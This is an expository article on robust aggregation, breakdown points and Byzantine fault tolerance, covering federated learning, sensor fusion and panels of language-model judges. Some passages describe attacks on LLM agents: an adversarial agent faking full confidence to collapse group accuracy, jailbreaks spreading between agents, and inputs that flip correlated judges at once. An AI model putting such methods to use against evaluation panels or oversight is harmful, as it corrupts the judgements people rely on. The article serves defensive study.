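# Robust aggregation and reputation weighting when most agents are compromised

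## Combining reports when some agents are compromised

Robust aggregation is the problem of combining reports from many sources into one answer when some sources may be faulty or hostile. It arises wherever a central server depends on sources it cannot inspect, such as phones that help train a shared model, sensors spread over a power grid, or language models that vote on which of two answers is better. In one family of methods, called reputation weighting, the server scores each source on its past reports and uses that score to set how much the source's next report counts.

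Each of n agents sends a server one report, which may be a single number or a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The server applies an *aggregation rule*, a function that turns the n reports into one output. An *honest* agent follows the protocol and reports what it observed, possibly with noise. A *compromised* agent may report anything. The number of compromised agents, or the upper bound that the server assumes, is f, and the honest share is α = (n − f)/n. The group has a *compromised majority* when f is at least n/2.

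Research papers usually call a compromised agent "Byzantine". The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which tells a story about a group of generals, some of whom are traitors.

### Where the problem comes up

A machine-learning model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and is trained to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. The *gradient* is a vector, with one entry per parameter, that points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training takes many small steps the opposite way. In *federated learning*, the data stay with many clients, often people's own devices. Each round, the server sends out the current parameters, every client computes a gradient on its own data and sends it back, and the server combines the gradients and takes a step. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi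 and colleagues, 2017) writes the step as x_{t+1} = x_t − γ_t · F(V_1, …, V_n), where x_t holds the parameters in round t, γ_t is the step size, V_i is the vector from worker i and F is the aggregation rule. In a common variant, each client takes several steps alone and uploads the resulting model for the server to average. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Dong, 2026) gives a phone keyboard already in production as one application. The server never sees what anyone typed, so it cannot directly check that a gradient came from real data.

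In sensor fusion, many sensors observe the same thing and send readings or yes/no decisions to a fusion centre, which acts as the server. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, sorts attacks by whether they target the observations, the sensors themselves, or the reports. Jamming belongs to the first group and doesn't quite fit the definitions, because a jammed sensor can be honest, following its protocol perfectly, and still send a wrong number that misleads the fusion centre. An engineer who wants a safe bound on f should therefore count jammed sensors too.

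In the newest case, several language models judge the same item as a panel, and a program takes the majority verdict. Developers use these verdicts to train other models, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) note in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, so a wrong verdict can affect those models. Some systems have no server. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) study agents that exchange answers directly. They distinguish faulty agents, which follow the protocol but get things wrong, from adversarial agents, which ignore the protocol. The other agents cannot tell the two kinds apart.

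### What the attacker can do, and what the server has to go on

Most of the theory assumes a very strong attacker. Blanchard and colleagues let the compromised workers coordinate and see the aggregation rule and every other worker's vector. Dong assumes the same. Few real attackers have all of these powers, but a guarantee that holds against the strongest attacker also holds against weaker ones, so nobody has to guess how much a particular attacker knows.

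A compromised agent can also misreport its own reliability. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), for instance, clients send a loss value along with the gradient, and compromised clients can falsify both. Lee and colleagues tested an earlier method that weights language-model agents by their self-reported confidence. One of the seven agents was adversarial and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, accuracy fell from 69.0% before the agents exchanged answers to 14.3% afterwards. When each agent scored its neighbours' answers instead, accuracy stayed at 69.5%. The test had only 30 questions, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

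A compromised agent need not misbehave all the time. It can send accurate reports for a thousand rounds and attack in the next one, which matters a great deal once the server rewards a good record. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) uses the hardest version of this to detect in a proof. Its compromised agents follow the protocol exactly but use inputs that the attacker picked, so the run looks exactly like one in which every agent is honest.

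The attacker does face some limits. The usual models trust the server and give the attacker no power to alter an honest agent's report.

The server sees n reports and typically assumes an upper bound on f, without knowing which workers are compromised. The bound is itself a guess, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) proves that guessing too low can make the result arbitrarily bad. For example, if a rule discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports, one extreme report beyond that number gets through. Some methods avoid the guess. Dong's server needs no value of f because it caps every worker's influence at the same fixed size, but the cap also limits honest workers, which biases the model.

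### Five agents and one number

Suppose five agents measure the same quantity and report 10.0, 10.2, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2. The first two are honest, and the true value is near 10. The other three are compromised and have agreed to report values near 20. So n = 5, f = 3 and α = 2/5.

A server that takes the mean gets 80.5/5 = 16.1, which is about 6 too high and which no agent reported. The attacker could have done this with one agent instead of three. If only the fifth agent is compromised and it can see the other four reports, which add up to 60.3, it can bring the mean to any target U by reporting 5U − 60.3. It would report 4,939.7 to get a mean of 1,000, or −60.3 to get a mean of 0.

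Unequal weights don't stop a single compromised worker from controlling the result. Blanchard and colleagues prove that one such worker can force any weighted sum λ_1V_1 + … + λ_nV_n with non-zero weights to equal any vector U. Worker n subtracts the other workers' weighted vectors from U, divides by λ_n, and reports the result. If its weight is smaller, it only has to report a larger vector. Only a weight of exactly zero stops the attack, and to set it the server must already know which worker is compromised.

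A report of 4,939.7 is easy to spot, but the three reports near 20 are not. They lie within 0.2 of one another, as do the two honest reports, 10.0 and 10.2, so anyone who sees only the list would take the honest pair for the outliers.

### How an attacker comes to hold a majority

An attacker has easier ways to compromise three agents out of five than breaking into each machine separately, which would often be unrealistic.

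Where anyone can register, one person can enrol enough false identities, which computer scientists call Sybils, to outnumber any fixed group of honest participants. The formal models mostly assume this can't happen. Dong fixes the identities of the workers, and Cambus and colleagues do not let compromised nodes take over others. Neither assumption holds automatically in an open system, and defending against false identities is a separate subject.

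The other route is to compromise existing agents. If forty of fifty sensors run the same firmware, an attacker who exploits one bug in it can compromise all forty, raising f from 0 to 40 within hours. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk for language-model agents. A compromised supplier, or a jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent, can raise the share of compromised agents while the system is running, but the classical guarantees assume a fixed number.

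Models from different companies still make many of the same errors, so combining them helps less than one would hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human annotators as the answer key. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With nine judges and ρ = 0.391, this gives 2.18, and adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

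Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on a benchmark of preference judgements, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Neither study included an attacker, and some of what Kohli counts as errors are on questions where the human annotators disagreed. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The finding that a single input can make most of a panel wrong at once still applies when there is an attacker. Someone who learns to find such inputs can swing the vote without controlling any judge. The condition f < n/2 does not require independence, but people usually believe it holds because many separate break-ins are unlikely, and that reason fails when the agents share flaws.

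### Closeness, identification and agreement

A "robust" system can mean one that produces an output close to the truth, identifies the honest agents, or gets the honest agents to agree on one value. It is easy to misapply a theorem about one of these goals to another.

Take closeness first. The server cannot observe the truth, so theorists substitute the honest reports and ask for an output near their average. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, a rule A is (f, κ)-robust if, for every set S of n − f reports with mean x̄_S,

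‖A(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖².

The squared distance from the output to the mean of S may be at most κ times the average squared spread within S. The bound has to hold for every S of that size because any of them might be the honest set. For the honest pair 10.0 and 10.2 the mean is 10.1 and the average squared spread is 0.01, so κ = 1 would require an output between 10.0 and 10.2. (The definition covers only f < n/2, so the example with three compromised agents already falls outside it.)

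Overestimating the number of compromised agents also raises the lower bound on κ. Chen and colleagues show that if the server assumes f̂ compromised agents and the true number is f ≤ f̂, κ cannot be smaller than f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 20 agents of which 2 are compromised, this lower bound is 0.125 if the server assumes 2 and 0.8 if it assumes 8.

Cambus and colleagues instead specify a region in which the output must lie. The strictest choice is the convex hull of the honest reports, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For vectors with d entries, this is possible only if fewer than n/(d + 1) agents are compromised, which makes it impractical for a model with millions of parameters. They therefore relax the requirement so that the output's distance from the centre of the smallest ball containing the honest reports can be up to c times the ball's radius. If a strict majority of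 agents are honest, this is possible with c below √2. All these definitions measure distance to the honest reports, so a rule can satisfy any of them and still be wrong if the honest agents share a bias.

A rule can give an answer close to the honest reports without identifying which agents are honest. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, returns the single report that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. That report may well come from a compromised agent. The guarantee still holds when 2f + 2 < n and the honest gradients are accurate enough, because Krum can select a compromised report only if it is close to honest ones. Conversely, a correct list of the honest agents is enough to get a close answer. Anyone who knew that the first two of the five agents were honest would answer 10.1 and ignore the majority. Such a list is hard to get, since a compromised agent that reports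 10.1 today looks the same as an honest one.

Agreement becomes a problem when there is no trusted server. A compromised agent can then send 10 to one neighbour and 20 to another, leaving the honest agents with different lists of reports. Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

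Three generals cannot guarantee agreement on an order if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He must attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if he received "retreat". If the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport et al.) extends the argument to larger groups by letting each of the three generals stand in for up to f others. This gives the classical condition n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the number of generals and f is the number of traitors.

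Unforgeable signatures remove that condition. The lieutenants show each other their orders, find the commander's signature on two contradictory ones, and both follow the same default order. With enough rounds of relaying, this works for any number of traitors.

Those theorems concern programs that execute a protocol exactly. Language-model agents may fail to agree even when none of them is compromised. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of agents exchanged proposals to settle on one number, and only 41.6% of 600 runs without a compromised agent ended in valid agreement. Both models tested were small, and the larger one, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B, so stronger models may well do better.

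Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device can supply meaningless values, and that their algorithms ensure only that every working processor uses the same ones. Without signatures, five agents can tolerate only one traitor, and tolerating three would require ten agents. With signatures, the two honest agents in the example can be certain they hold the same five reports. If both then take the mean, they will agree on 16.1, even though it includes the reports of the three compromised agents.

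## The breakdown point and why it stops at one half

The *breakdown point* of an aggregation rule is the smallest share of the reports that an attacker must replace to move the output arbitrarily far. For the mean of five reports it is one fifth, because a single compromised agent can move the mean to any value. The median's breakdown point is about one half, and no rule whose output shifts along with its data has a higher one. The condition f < n/2 in the classical guarantees reflects this limit.

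Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis. The most careful account of its ceiling of one half is a 2005 exchange in the *Annals of Statistics*. Davies and Gather (2005) asked what the ceiling depends on in *Breakdown and groups*. The journal published their paper with six replies, all titled *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, from Genton and Lucas (2005), Hampel (2005), He (2005), Oja (2005), Rousseeuw (2005) and Tyler (2005).

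Hampel's thesis used a linear approximation to predict how a statistic responds to a little contamination. He recalls in his reply that he arrived at the breakdown point by asking how much contamination the approximation could take. The simplest answer he could think of was the distance to the nearest point at which the statistic becomes infinite. As a rule of thumb, he finds the linear predictions very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable somewhat beyond half of it.

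### Counting replaced reports

Hampel's definition was for infinitely large samples. Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983) simplified it for a finite list, and Davies and Gather use their version. For a rule T and a list of reports x = (x_1, …, x_n), the breakdown point is

ε*(T, x) = (1/n) · min{ m : sup_y |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞ },

where y ranges over all lists that differ from x in at most m places. To compute it, let the attacker change one report, then two, and so on, and stop at the first m for which the possible damage has no finite limit.

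The mean fails at m = 1, so its breakdown point is 1/n. The median of five reports is the third in order of size. If the attacker replaces two, at most two reports can lie above the highest honest one and at most two below the lowest, so the median stays within the honest range. If the attacker replaces three and sets them all to 4,939.7, the median is 4,939.7. For general n, the median's breakdown point is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, as *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) also states. That is 3/5 for five agents and 3/6 for six. In both cases the median breaks down once honest agents no longer outnumber compromised ones.

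Donoho and Huber also defined a version of the breakdown point in which the attacker adds reports without changing the honest ones. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) uses this version. It fits an attacker who enrols false identities, while the replacement version fits one who breaks into existing agents. The breakdown points are nearly the same under both. With N honest reports, the mean breaks down when one bad report is added, a share of 1/(N+1), and the median breaks down when there are as many added reports as honest ones.

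### Why no equivariant rule does better

A rule is *translation equivariant* if adding a constant c to every report adds c to the output:

T(x_1 + c, …, x_n + c) = T(x_1, …, x_n) + c.

If every sensor in a thermometer network switches from Celsius to kelvin, each reading rises by 273.15, and the combined temperature should rise by 273.15 too. The mean and the median both have this property.

The proof that such rules cannot beat one half needs only a list that one can explain in two ways. Suppose six honest agents would report

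A = (1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3),

and an attacker adds a large number λ to the last three. The server receives the six-number sample that Davies and Gather use:

M = (1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ).

Let B be the list A with λ added to all six reports. M differs from A in its last three places and from B in its first three, so corrupting half the reports can turn either list into M. By equivariance, T(B) = T(A) + λ, so the two correct outputs are λ apart. The server receives M in either case and can give only one answer, T(M), which must be at least λ/2 away from at least one of T(A) and T(B).

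If T(M) is far from T(A), changing three reports in A has already done the damage. Suppose instead that it is far from T(B). Subtract λ from every number in M to get

M − λ = (1.5 − λ, 1.8 − λ, 1.3 − λ, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3),

which is A with its first three reports changed. By equivariance, T(M − λ) − T(A) = T(M) − T(B), so the output has again moved by at least λ/2. Either way, an attacker who controls the right three of the six agents can move the output by λ/2 or more, and λ can be as large as the attacker likes. The breakdown point is therefore at most 3/6.

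The argument holds even if the two halves of A differ. Oja writes the general case for an even number of reports as one equation, in which the output after shifting one half up and the output after shifting the other half down must differ by exactly the size of the shift. With an odd number, the attacker needs the larger part, so the breakdown point is at most ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, which the median attains. Rousseeuw notes that statisticians have known this bound since Donoho's work in 1982.

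The median of the list M is 1.55 + λ/2. With λ = 1,000 that is 501.55, whereas the honest agents alone would have given 1.5. The median fails suddenly. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, take 20 values drawn from a normal distribution around zero and move them one at a time about 200 units to the right. The median is still near zero after nine moves, but the tenth raises it to about 100.

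Their theorem also covers other transformations, as long as repeating one can move the output arbitrarily far. The ceiling becomes (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of the reports that such a transformation leaves in place. A shift moves every report, so Δ = 0. Measures of spread have a lower ceiling, because stretching the data around one value doesn't move reports equal to that value. If four of ten reports are identical, Δ is 0.4 and no scale-equivariant measure of spread can have a breakdown point above 30%. An estimate of spread also counts as broken if the attacker can force it to zero. The usual robust choice, the median distance from the median, reaches only 1/2 − Δ, or 10% here. This matters for any server that estimates the spread and then discards reports too far from the centre.

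### Rules that ignore equivariance

A rule that always outputs 7 has a breakdown point of 1, since no number of compromised agents can change its output. That rule is useless, but a sensible rule can also have a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather clip an ordinary estimate to the interval from −n to n, so the output can never become infinite. As n grows, the clipping matters less, so on clean data the rule still converges to the right answer. They also point out that prior knowledge of the range of possible values gives a breakdown point of 1 directly.

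Raising the breakdown point can do little to protect the estimate. Suppose that the server in the five-agent example knows that the true value lies between 0 and 30 and clips the mean to that interval. The clipped mean has a breakdown point of 1, but with three compromised agents reporting near 20 it still outputs 16.1, and a single compromised agent can still move the output anywhere from 0 to 30. He accepts that clipping is mathematically legitimate but says it violates the spirit of the concept. Knowing the range does help, because the agents don't control it and it caps the error at 30. A wider range would help less.

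Genton and Lucas propose changing the definition so that a rule has broken down when its output no longer carries information about the honest data. One enormous report fixes the clipped rule's output at n or −n, so the rule breaks down immediately, which seems right. Davies and Gather reply that a trivial change to the rule defeats this definition. If the rule adds a tiny term that depends on all the reports, such as 1/n times the average of their sines, its output varies with the honest data again. The modified rule then counts as surviving until every report is corrupt, although in practice it is as bad as before.

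They also argue that the size of the error should count. If a regulator made an insurer assume that every man lives to 75, the insurer would be using a constant that carries no information. It would notice the effect, but would face ruin only if the prescribed number were 65, which is much further from how long men actually live. This seems to be the stronger position for aggregation, where the server usually cares how wrong the answer is.

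The common argument for the ceiling is that nobody can tell good data from bad when over half the data are bad. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) presents this as common sense, but only for equivariant rules. Tyler agrees with Davies and Gather that the argument has a clear meaning only for problems with a suitable family of transformations, such as shifts. Without equivariance, a rule may favour some answers in advance, and the two explanations of the list M need not count equally.

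### Attackers who copy and faults that don't

Davies and Gather then change one number in their sample:

(1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.51 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ).

The median still gives 1.55 + λ/2. But the upper three reports are no longer an exact copy of the lower three, and the rejoinder describes a translation-equivariant rule that uses this difference. The rule stores the pattern 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 as a template, finds the shift and stretch that best fit the template to three of the reports, and outputs the shift. The lower three fit perfectly with a shift of 0 and the upper three do not, so the output stays at 0 however large λ becomes. On the original sample both groups fit perfectly, so the quality of the fit does not determine which group's shift the rule outputs.

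The template rule appears to pass the ceiling only because it decides in advance which group to trust. Suppose the honest list is (1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.51, 1.8, 1.3) and the attacker lowers the first three reports by λ. The exact match to the template is now at −λ, and the output follows it. Rousseeuw points out that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so one bad list is enough to show it. He adds that the median's failure on the altered sample follows from another property, that the median moves by at most δ if no report moves by more than δ. Hampel guesses that a rule like the template one would have a breakdown point of only 0.005 under his original definition, which also counts small shifts in many reports as contamination. Davies and Gather concede that it must be low.

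Computer vision motivated the example, because a program there may have to find a few points close to a line among 99% noise. An equivariant rule can find them because random noise is very unlikely to reproduce the line elsewhere. If one rules out corruptions that repeat the signal, equivariant rules can have breakdown points above one half.

Tyler gives a more practical family of such rules. Each report pulls the answer towards itself, but the pull fades to nothing with distance, so the answer settles where reports are densest. If the bad reports are more spread out than the good ones, such a rule can work even when most reports are bad. It can also fail when only a small minority are bad. In Tyler's simulation, 80% of the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 20% from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The answer falls within the tight 20%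 when the pull fades quickly, but moves back to the main group when it fades more slowly.

So the ceiling of one half is too pessimistic for sensors that fail independently and report scattered values, but it is correct for the attackers assumed in most of the theory, who see the honest reports and can collude. These attackers can send an exact shifted copy of the honest reports or bunch their own as tightly as they like, as the three compromised agents who report 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 do.

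### Reports with many dimensions

A gradient is a vector with d entries, and the highest possible breakdown point for translation-equivariant rules is still one half in every dimension. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the reports, reaches it. Statisticians often also require a rule T to be *affine equivariant*, meaning that T(Ax_1 + b, …, Ax_n + b) = A·T(x_1, …, x_n) + b for every vector b and every invertible matrix A. Rotating the reports, stretching one coordinate or mixing several coordinates then transforms the answer in the same way. This stronger requirement can lower the breakdown point.

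Davies and Gather give an example in two dimensions, with a third of the reports at each of the points (0, 1), (0, −1) and (s√3, 0). For any two corners of this triangle, an affine map swaps them and keeps the third in place. The swap leaves the list of reports unchanged, so it must also leave the output unchanged. The only point that all three swaps leave in place is the centre of the triangle, (s/√3, 0), so the output must be there. An attacker who controls the third of the reports at (s√3, 0) can therefore move the output as far as desired by increasing s. In d dimensions, the same argument with d + 1 corners shows that the breakdown point is at most 1/(d+1).

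That ceiling applies only to some arrangements of the honest reports. Davies and Gather show that a breakdown point of one half is attainable for certain samples. Rousseeuw considers data in which no more than d reports lie on any one hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Several known affine-equivariant rules then have a breakdown point of ⌊(n − d + 1)/2⌋/n. He proves that a rule can exceed this only if its output sometimes comes arbitrarily close to the edge of the reports' convex hull or falls outside it, which is odd behaviour for a robust rule. With 100 reports and ten dimensions, his formula gives 45%, compared with 9% for the worst arrangement.

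Chen and Cherapanamjeri (2023), in *Statistical Barriers to Affine-equivariant Estimation*, explain why a breakdown point near one half offers less protection than it seems to. The well-known Stahel-Donoho rule has a breakdown point approaching one half, but its error can grow without limit as the data approach a degenerate arrangement. Chen and Cherapanamjeri measure error relative to the data's spread in each direction, the natural measure for affine-equivariant rules. If 1/(d+1) of the data are corrupt in d dimensions, for any rule and any error bound there is a distribution on which the rule exceeds the bound with probability at least 1/(d+1). They also construct a rule that works up to a corrupt share of 1/(6d). Its error from corruption grows as √d times the square root of the corrupt share, whereas the best rules for error measured by ordinary distance avoid the factor √d.

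For a model with a million parameters, 1/(d+1) is about one in a million. Hampel advises giving up exact affine equivariance, partly because gross errors often affect single coordinates. Krum and the geometric median use Euclidean distance, so they are not affine equivariant.

### Limited damage and yes/no outputs

A rule can give a bad answer even when the share of compromised agents is below its breakdown point. Suppose five agents would honestly report 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, with a median of 10. According to Oja, an attacker can move the median anywhere from 9 to 11 with one compromised agent, and anywhere from 8 to 12 with two. If a reading of 12 would shut down a reactor, two compromised agents could cause a shutdown even though the median's breakdown point is 3/5.

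Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, replace "arbitrarily far" with a chosen distance η. Their threshold breakdown point is

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule T on a set of n inputs x is the smallest fraction of those inputs that must be changed to shift the output by at least η: BP_η(T, x) = (1/n) · min{ m : |T(y) − T(x)| ≥ η for some y that differs from x in at most m places }.

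As η goes to infinity, this becomes the classical definition. For the median of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the breakdown point is 1/5 when η = 1, 2/5 when η = 2 and 3/5 for any η above 2. Ke and Avella Medina use the term m-sensitivity for the reverse measure, which is how far m changed reports can move the output. For this median, it is 1 when m = 1, 2 when m = 2 and infinite when m = 3.

They derive an exact formula for rules that balance capped pulls. Report x_i pulls a candidate answer θ with strength ψ(x_i − θ), where ψ never decreases and levels off at −B and B, and the output is the θ at which all the pulls add up to zero. To raise the output, an attacker does best to replace the m lowest reports with enormous ones, each of which pulls upwards with the full strength B. The output can rise by η as long as

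Σ_{i>m} ψ(x_(i) − (θ̂ + η)) + mB ≥ 0,

where x_(i) is the i-th smallest report and θ̂ is the output before the attack. However far the output has moved, the remaining n − m honest reports can pull back with a total strength of at most (n − m)B. Once m is at least n − m, they cannot stop it at any distance, and the ceiling of one half appears again. Below that point, the spread of the honest reports determines the damage. In simulations with 1,000 data points, Ke and Avella Medina found that data with more extreme values tended to allow larger shifts for the same number of changes. The classical breakdown point would be the same for all of them.

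Votes need a different repair, because a yes/no output cannot be driven to infinity. Under the classical definition, a majority vote therefore never breaks down, even if the attacker controls every voter. The proof of the one-half ceiling also fails for votes. It needs a transformation that can be repeated to carry the output to infinity, but the natural transformation of a vote swaps yes and no, and doing that twice restores the original. Tyler notes that the same difficulty arises for any bounded set of outputs, including directions in space, and leaves it unsettled.

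Ke and Avella Medina extend a definition by Zhang (1996) for statistical tests, which also give one of two answers. The breakdown point of a test is the smallest share of observations that an attacker must change to reverse its decision. They apply it to a trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure, in which 10 men took calcium and 11 took a placebo. The original data do not show an effect at the 5% significance level, but changing a single observation can make the result significant. At the stricter 0.1% level, one change is not enough.

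The same definition applies to a panel of nine language models that decides by majority. If the models split 5–4, an attacker needs to change one vote, a share of 1/9. Reversing a 7–2 split takes three changed votes, and reversing a unanimous verdict takes five. One half is again the most that any reasonable rule can guarantee in advance. A rule that follows the panel whenever it is unanimous must still give some answer to five yes votes and four no votes. An attacker could have produced that list by changing four votes from a unanimous yes or five from a unanimous no. If the rule answers no, four changes can therefore reverse a unanimous yes, and if it answers yes, five can reverse a unanimous no.

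Both of the newer measures start from the reports received, some of which may already be compromised. For the list 10.0, 10.2, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2, the median is 20.0, and replacing 20.2 with 0 lowers it to 10.2. A server that computed the threshold breakdown point would find that changing one report out of five can move its answer by 9.8. This is a useful warning that the reports fall into two groups, but it does not show that the smaller group is the honest one.

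## What the standard rules do beyond their limits

People who call a robust rule "undefined" when most agents are compromised may mean any of four things. The formula may have no value because it takes the average of an empty list, which a programmer can catch. The formula may have a value, but its error bound may be infinite or meaningless. The rule may run normally and return a number that the attacker chose, with no sign in the output that this happened. Or the server may have run the rule with a wrong guess for f, so that the guarantee applies to a different situation from the server's.

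The example with honest reports of 10.0 and 10.2 and compromised reports of 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 produces all four failures.

### The rules on five agents

The *trimmed mean* sorts the reports, drops the b lowest and the b highest, and averages the n − 2b that remain. For vectors, the server does this separately in each coordinate, so it may drop different agents in different coordinates. With b = 1 it drops 10.0 and 20.2 and averages the other three to get 16.77. With b = 2 only 20.0 remains. To allow for all three compromised agents, the server would have to set b = 3, which makes n − 2b equal to −1. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines the rule only for trimming shares below one half, which excludes this case, but software may not enforce that limit. A program that averages an empty list will often stop or return "not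 a number", but one that adds up the empty list and divides by −1 returns 0, which looks like an ordinary answer.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value in each coordinate. It has no parameter to set and is always defined. Here it is 20.0. The geometric median is the same as the median in one dimension, so it is also 20.0. With vectors the two can differ, but a compromised majority controls both. In the geometric median, every report pulls on the output with the same strength, however far away it is. If three of five agents all send the vector v, the two honest reports pull away from v with a combined strength of at most 2, which is too weak to overcome the strength of 3 holding the output at v, so the output is exactly v.

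Krum, from 2017, scores each report by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the report with the lowest score. With n = 5 and f = 1, it uses two neighbours. The report 20.1 scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the other two compromised reports score 0.05 each. The honest reports 10.0 and 10.2 score 100.04 and 96.08, because each has only one close neighbour. Krum therefore returns 20.1. The condition 2f + 2 < n holds for n = 5 and f = 1, so the server gets no warning from the calculation.

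With f = 3 there are n − f − 2 = 0 neighbours, so every score is zero. Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the worker with the smallest identifier, so Krum returns 10.0, the report of the honest agent listed first. If the attacker had registered first, Krum would have returned a compromised agent's report.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses a slightly adapted Krum that uses the n − f nearest reports and counts the report itself as one of them. For f = 3 that leaves each report one neighbour, so the scores are no longer all zero. The two honest reports are 0.2 apart and score 0.04 each, while the three compromised reports are only 0.1 apart and score 0.01 each, so the rule returns a compromised report.

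Two related rules average several reports instead of returning one. *MultiKrum* averages the m reports with the lowest Krum scores, often with m = n − f. *Minimum-diameter averaging* averages the set of n − f reports with the smallest maximum pairwise distance. The table gives the output of each rule for three settings of f (or b). Ties go to the agents listed first.

| Rule | Set to 1 | Set to 2 | Set to 3 |
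|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 16.77 | 20.0 | no value |
| Krum, original | 20.1 | 20.0 | 10.0, by tie-break |
| Krum, adapted | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | 17.63 | 20.1 | 20.05 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 17.63 | 20.1 | 20.05 |
| Both medians | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Apart from the accidental 10.0, every output is at least 6 too high. Raising the setting towards the true number of compromised agents doesn't help. It mostly makes the rules discard more of the honest reports, which are now the outliers.

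The same rules would work with enough honest agents. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) lists the smallest groups for which the guarantees hold: 2f + 1 agents for minimum-diameter averaging and the geometric median, 2f + 3 for Krum, and 4f + 3 for Bulyan, the rule the paper introduces. Bulyan runs another rule repeatedly to select reports, then averages the values nearest the median in each coordinate. With three compromised agents (f = 3), the minimum group sizes are 7, 9 and 15. Besides needing 2f + 1 agents, minimum-diameter averaging has to search all possible subsets. With 57 agents and f = 27, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ of them, and the paper estimates that a single aggregation would take more than five months at a billion subsets per second.

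### A guarantee with n − 2f in the denominator

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah et al.) introduces the (f, κ)-robustness criterion, in which a smaller κ is a stronger guarantee. It proves that a rule can meet the criterion only if n > 2f, and that κ is then at least f/(n − 2f).

The proof for n = 5 and f = 1 uses the reports 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the four zeros are the honest reports, they have no spread, so the output must be 0. But the honest reports might instead be three of the zeros and the 1. Their mean is 1/4 and their average squared spread is 3/16, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 1/16. The criterion requires 1/16 ≤ κ · 3/16, which gives κ ≥ 1/3. The reports 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 give κ ≥ 2 for f = 2 in the same way.

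If f = 3 and the five agents report 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, any two of them could be the honest ones. The output must be 0 if the honest agents are the two that reported 0, and 1 if they are two of those that reported 1. No output satisfies both conditions, so no κ works, however large.

The formula f/(n − 2f) nevertheless gives a number for f = 3, namely −3. If one took it at face value, every rule would satisfy κ ≥ −3, and the problem would look easiest where it has become impossible. The same thing happens with the values of κ that Allouah and colleagues prove for particular rules:

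| n = 5 | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule, f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | 2 | −3 |
| Trimmed mean, 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 2.7 | 36 | 36 |
| Krum, adapted, 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8 | 18 | −12 |
| Both medians, 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 7.1 | 36 | 16 |

The entries in the last column are meaningless because the proofs assume f < n/2. The medians appear to have a better guarantee with three compromised agents than with two because squaring removes the minus sign. A monitoring program that computes κ from an estimate of f should first check that f < n/2.

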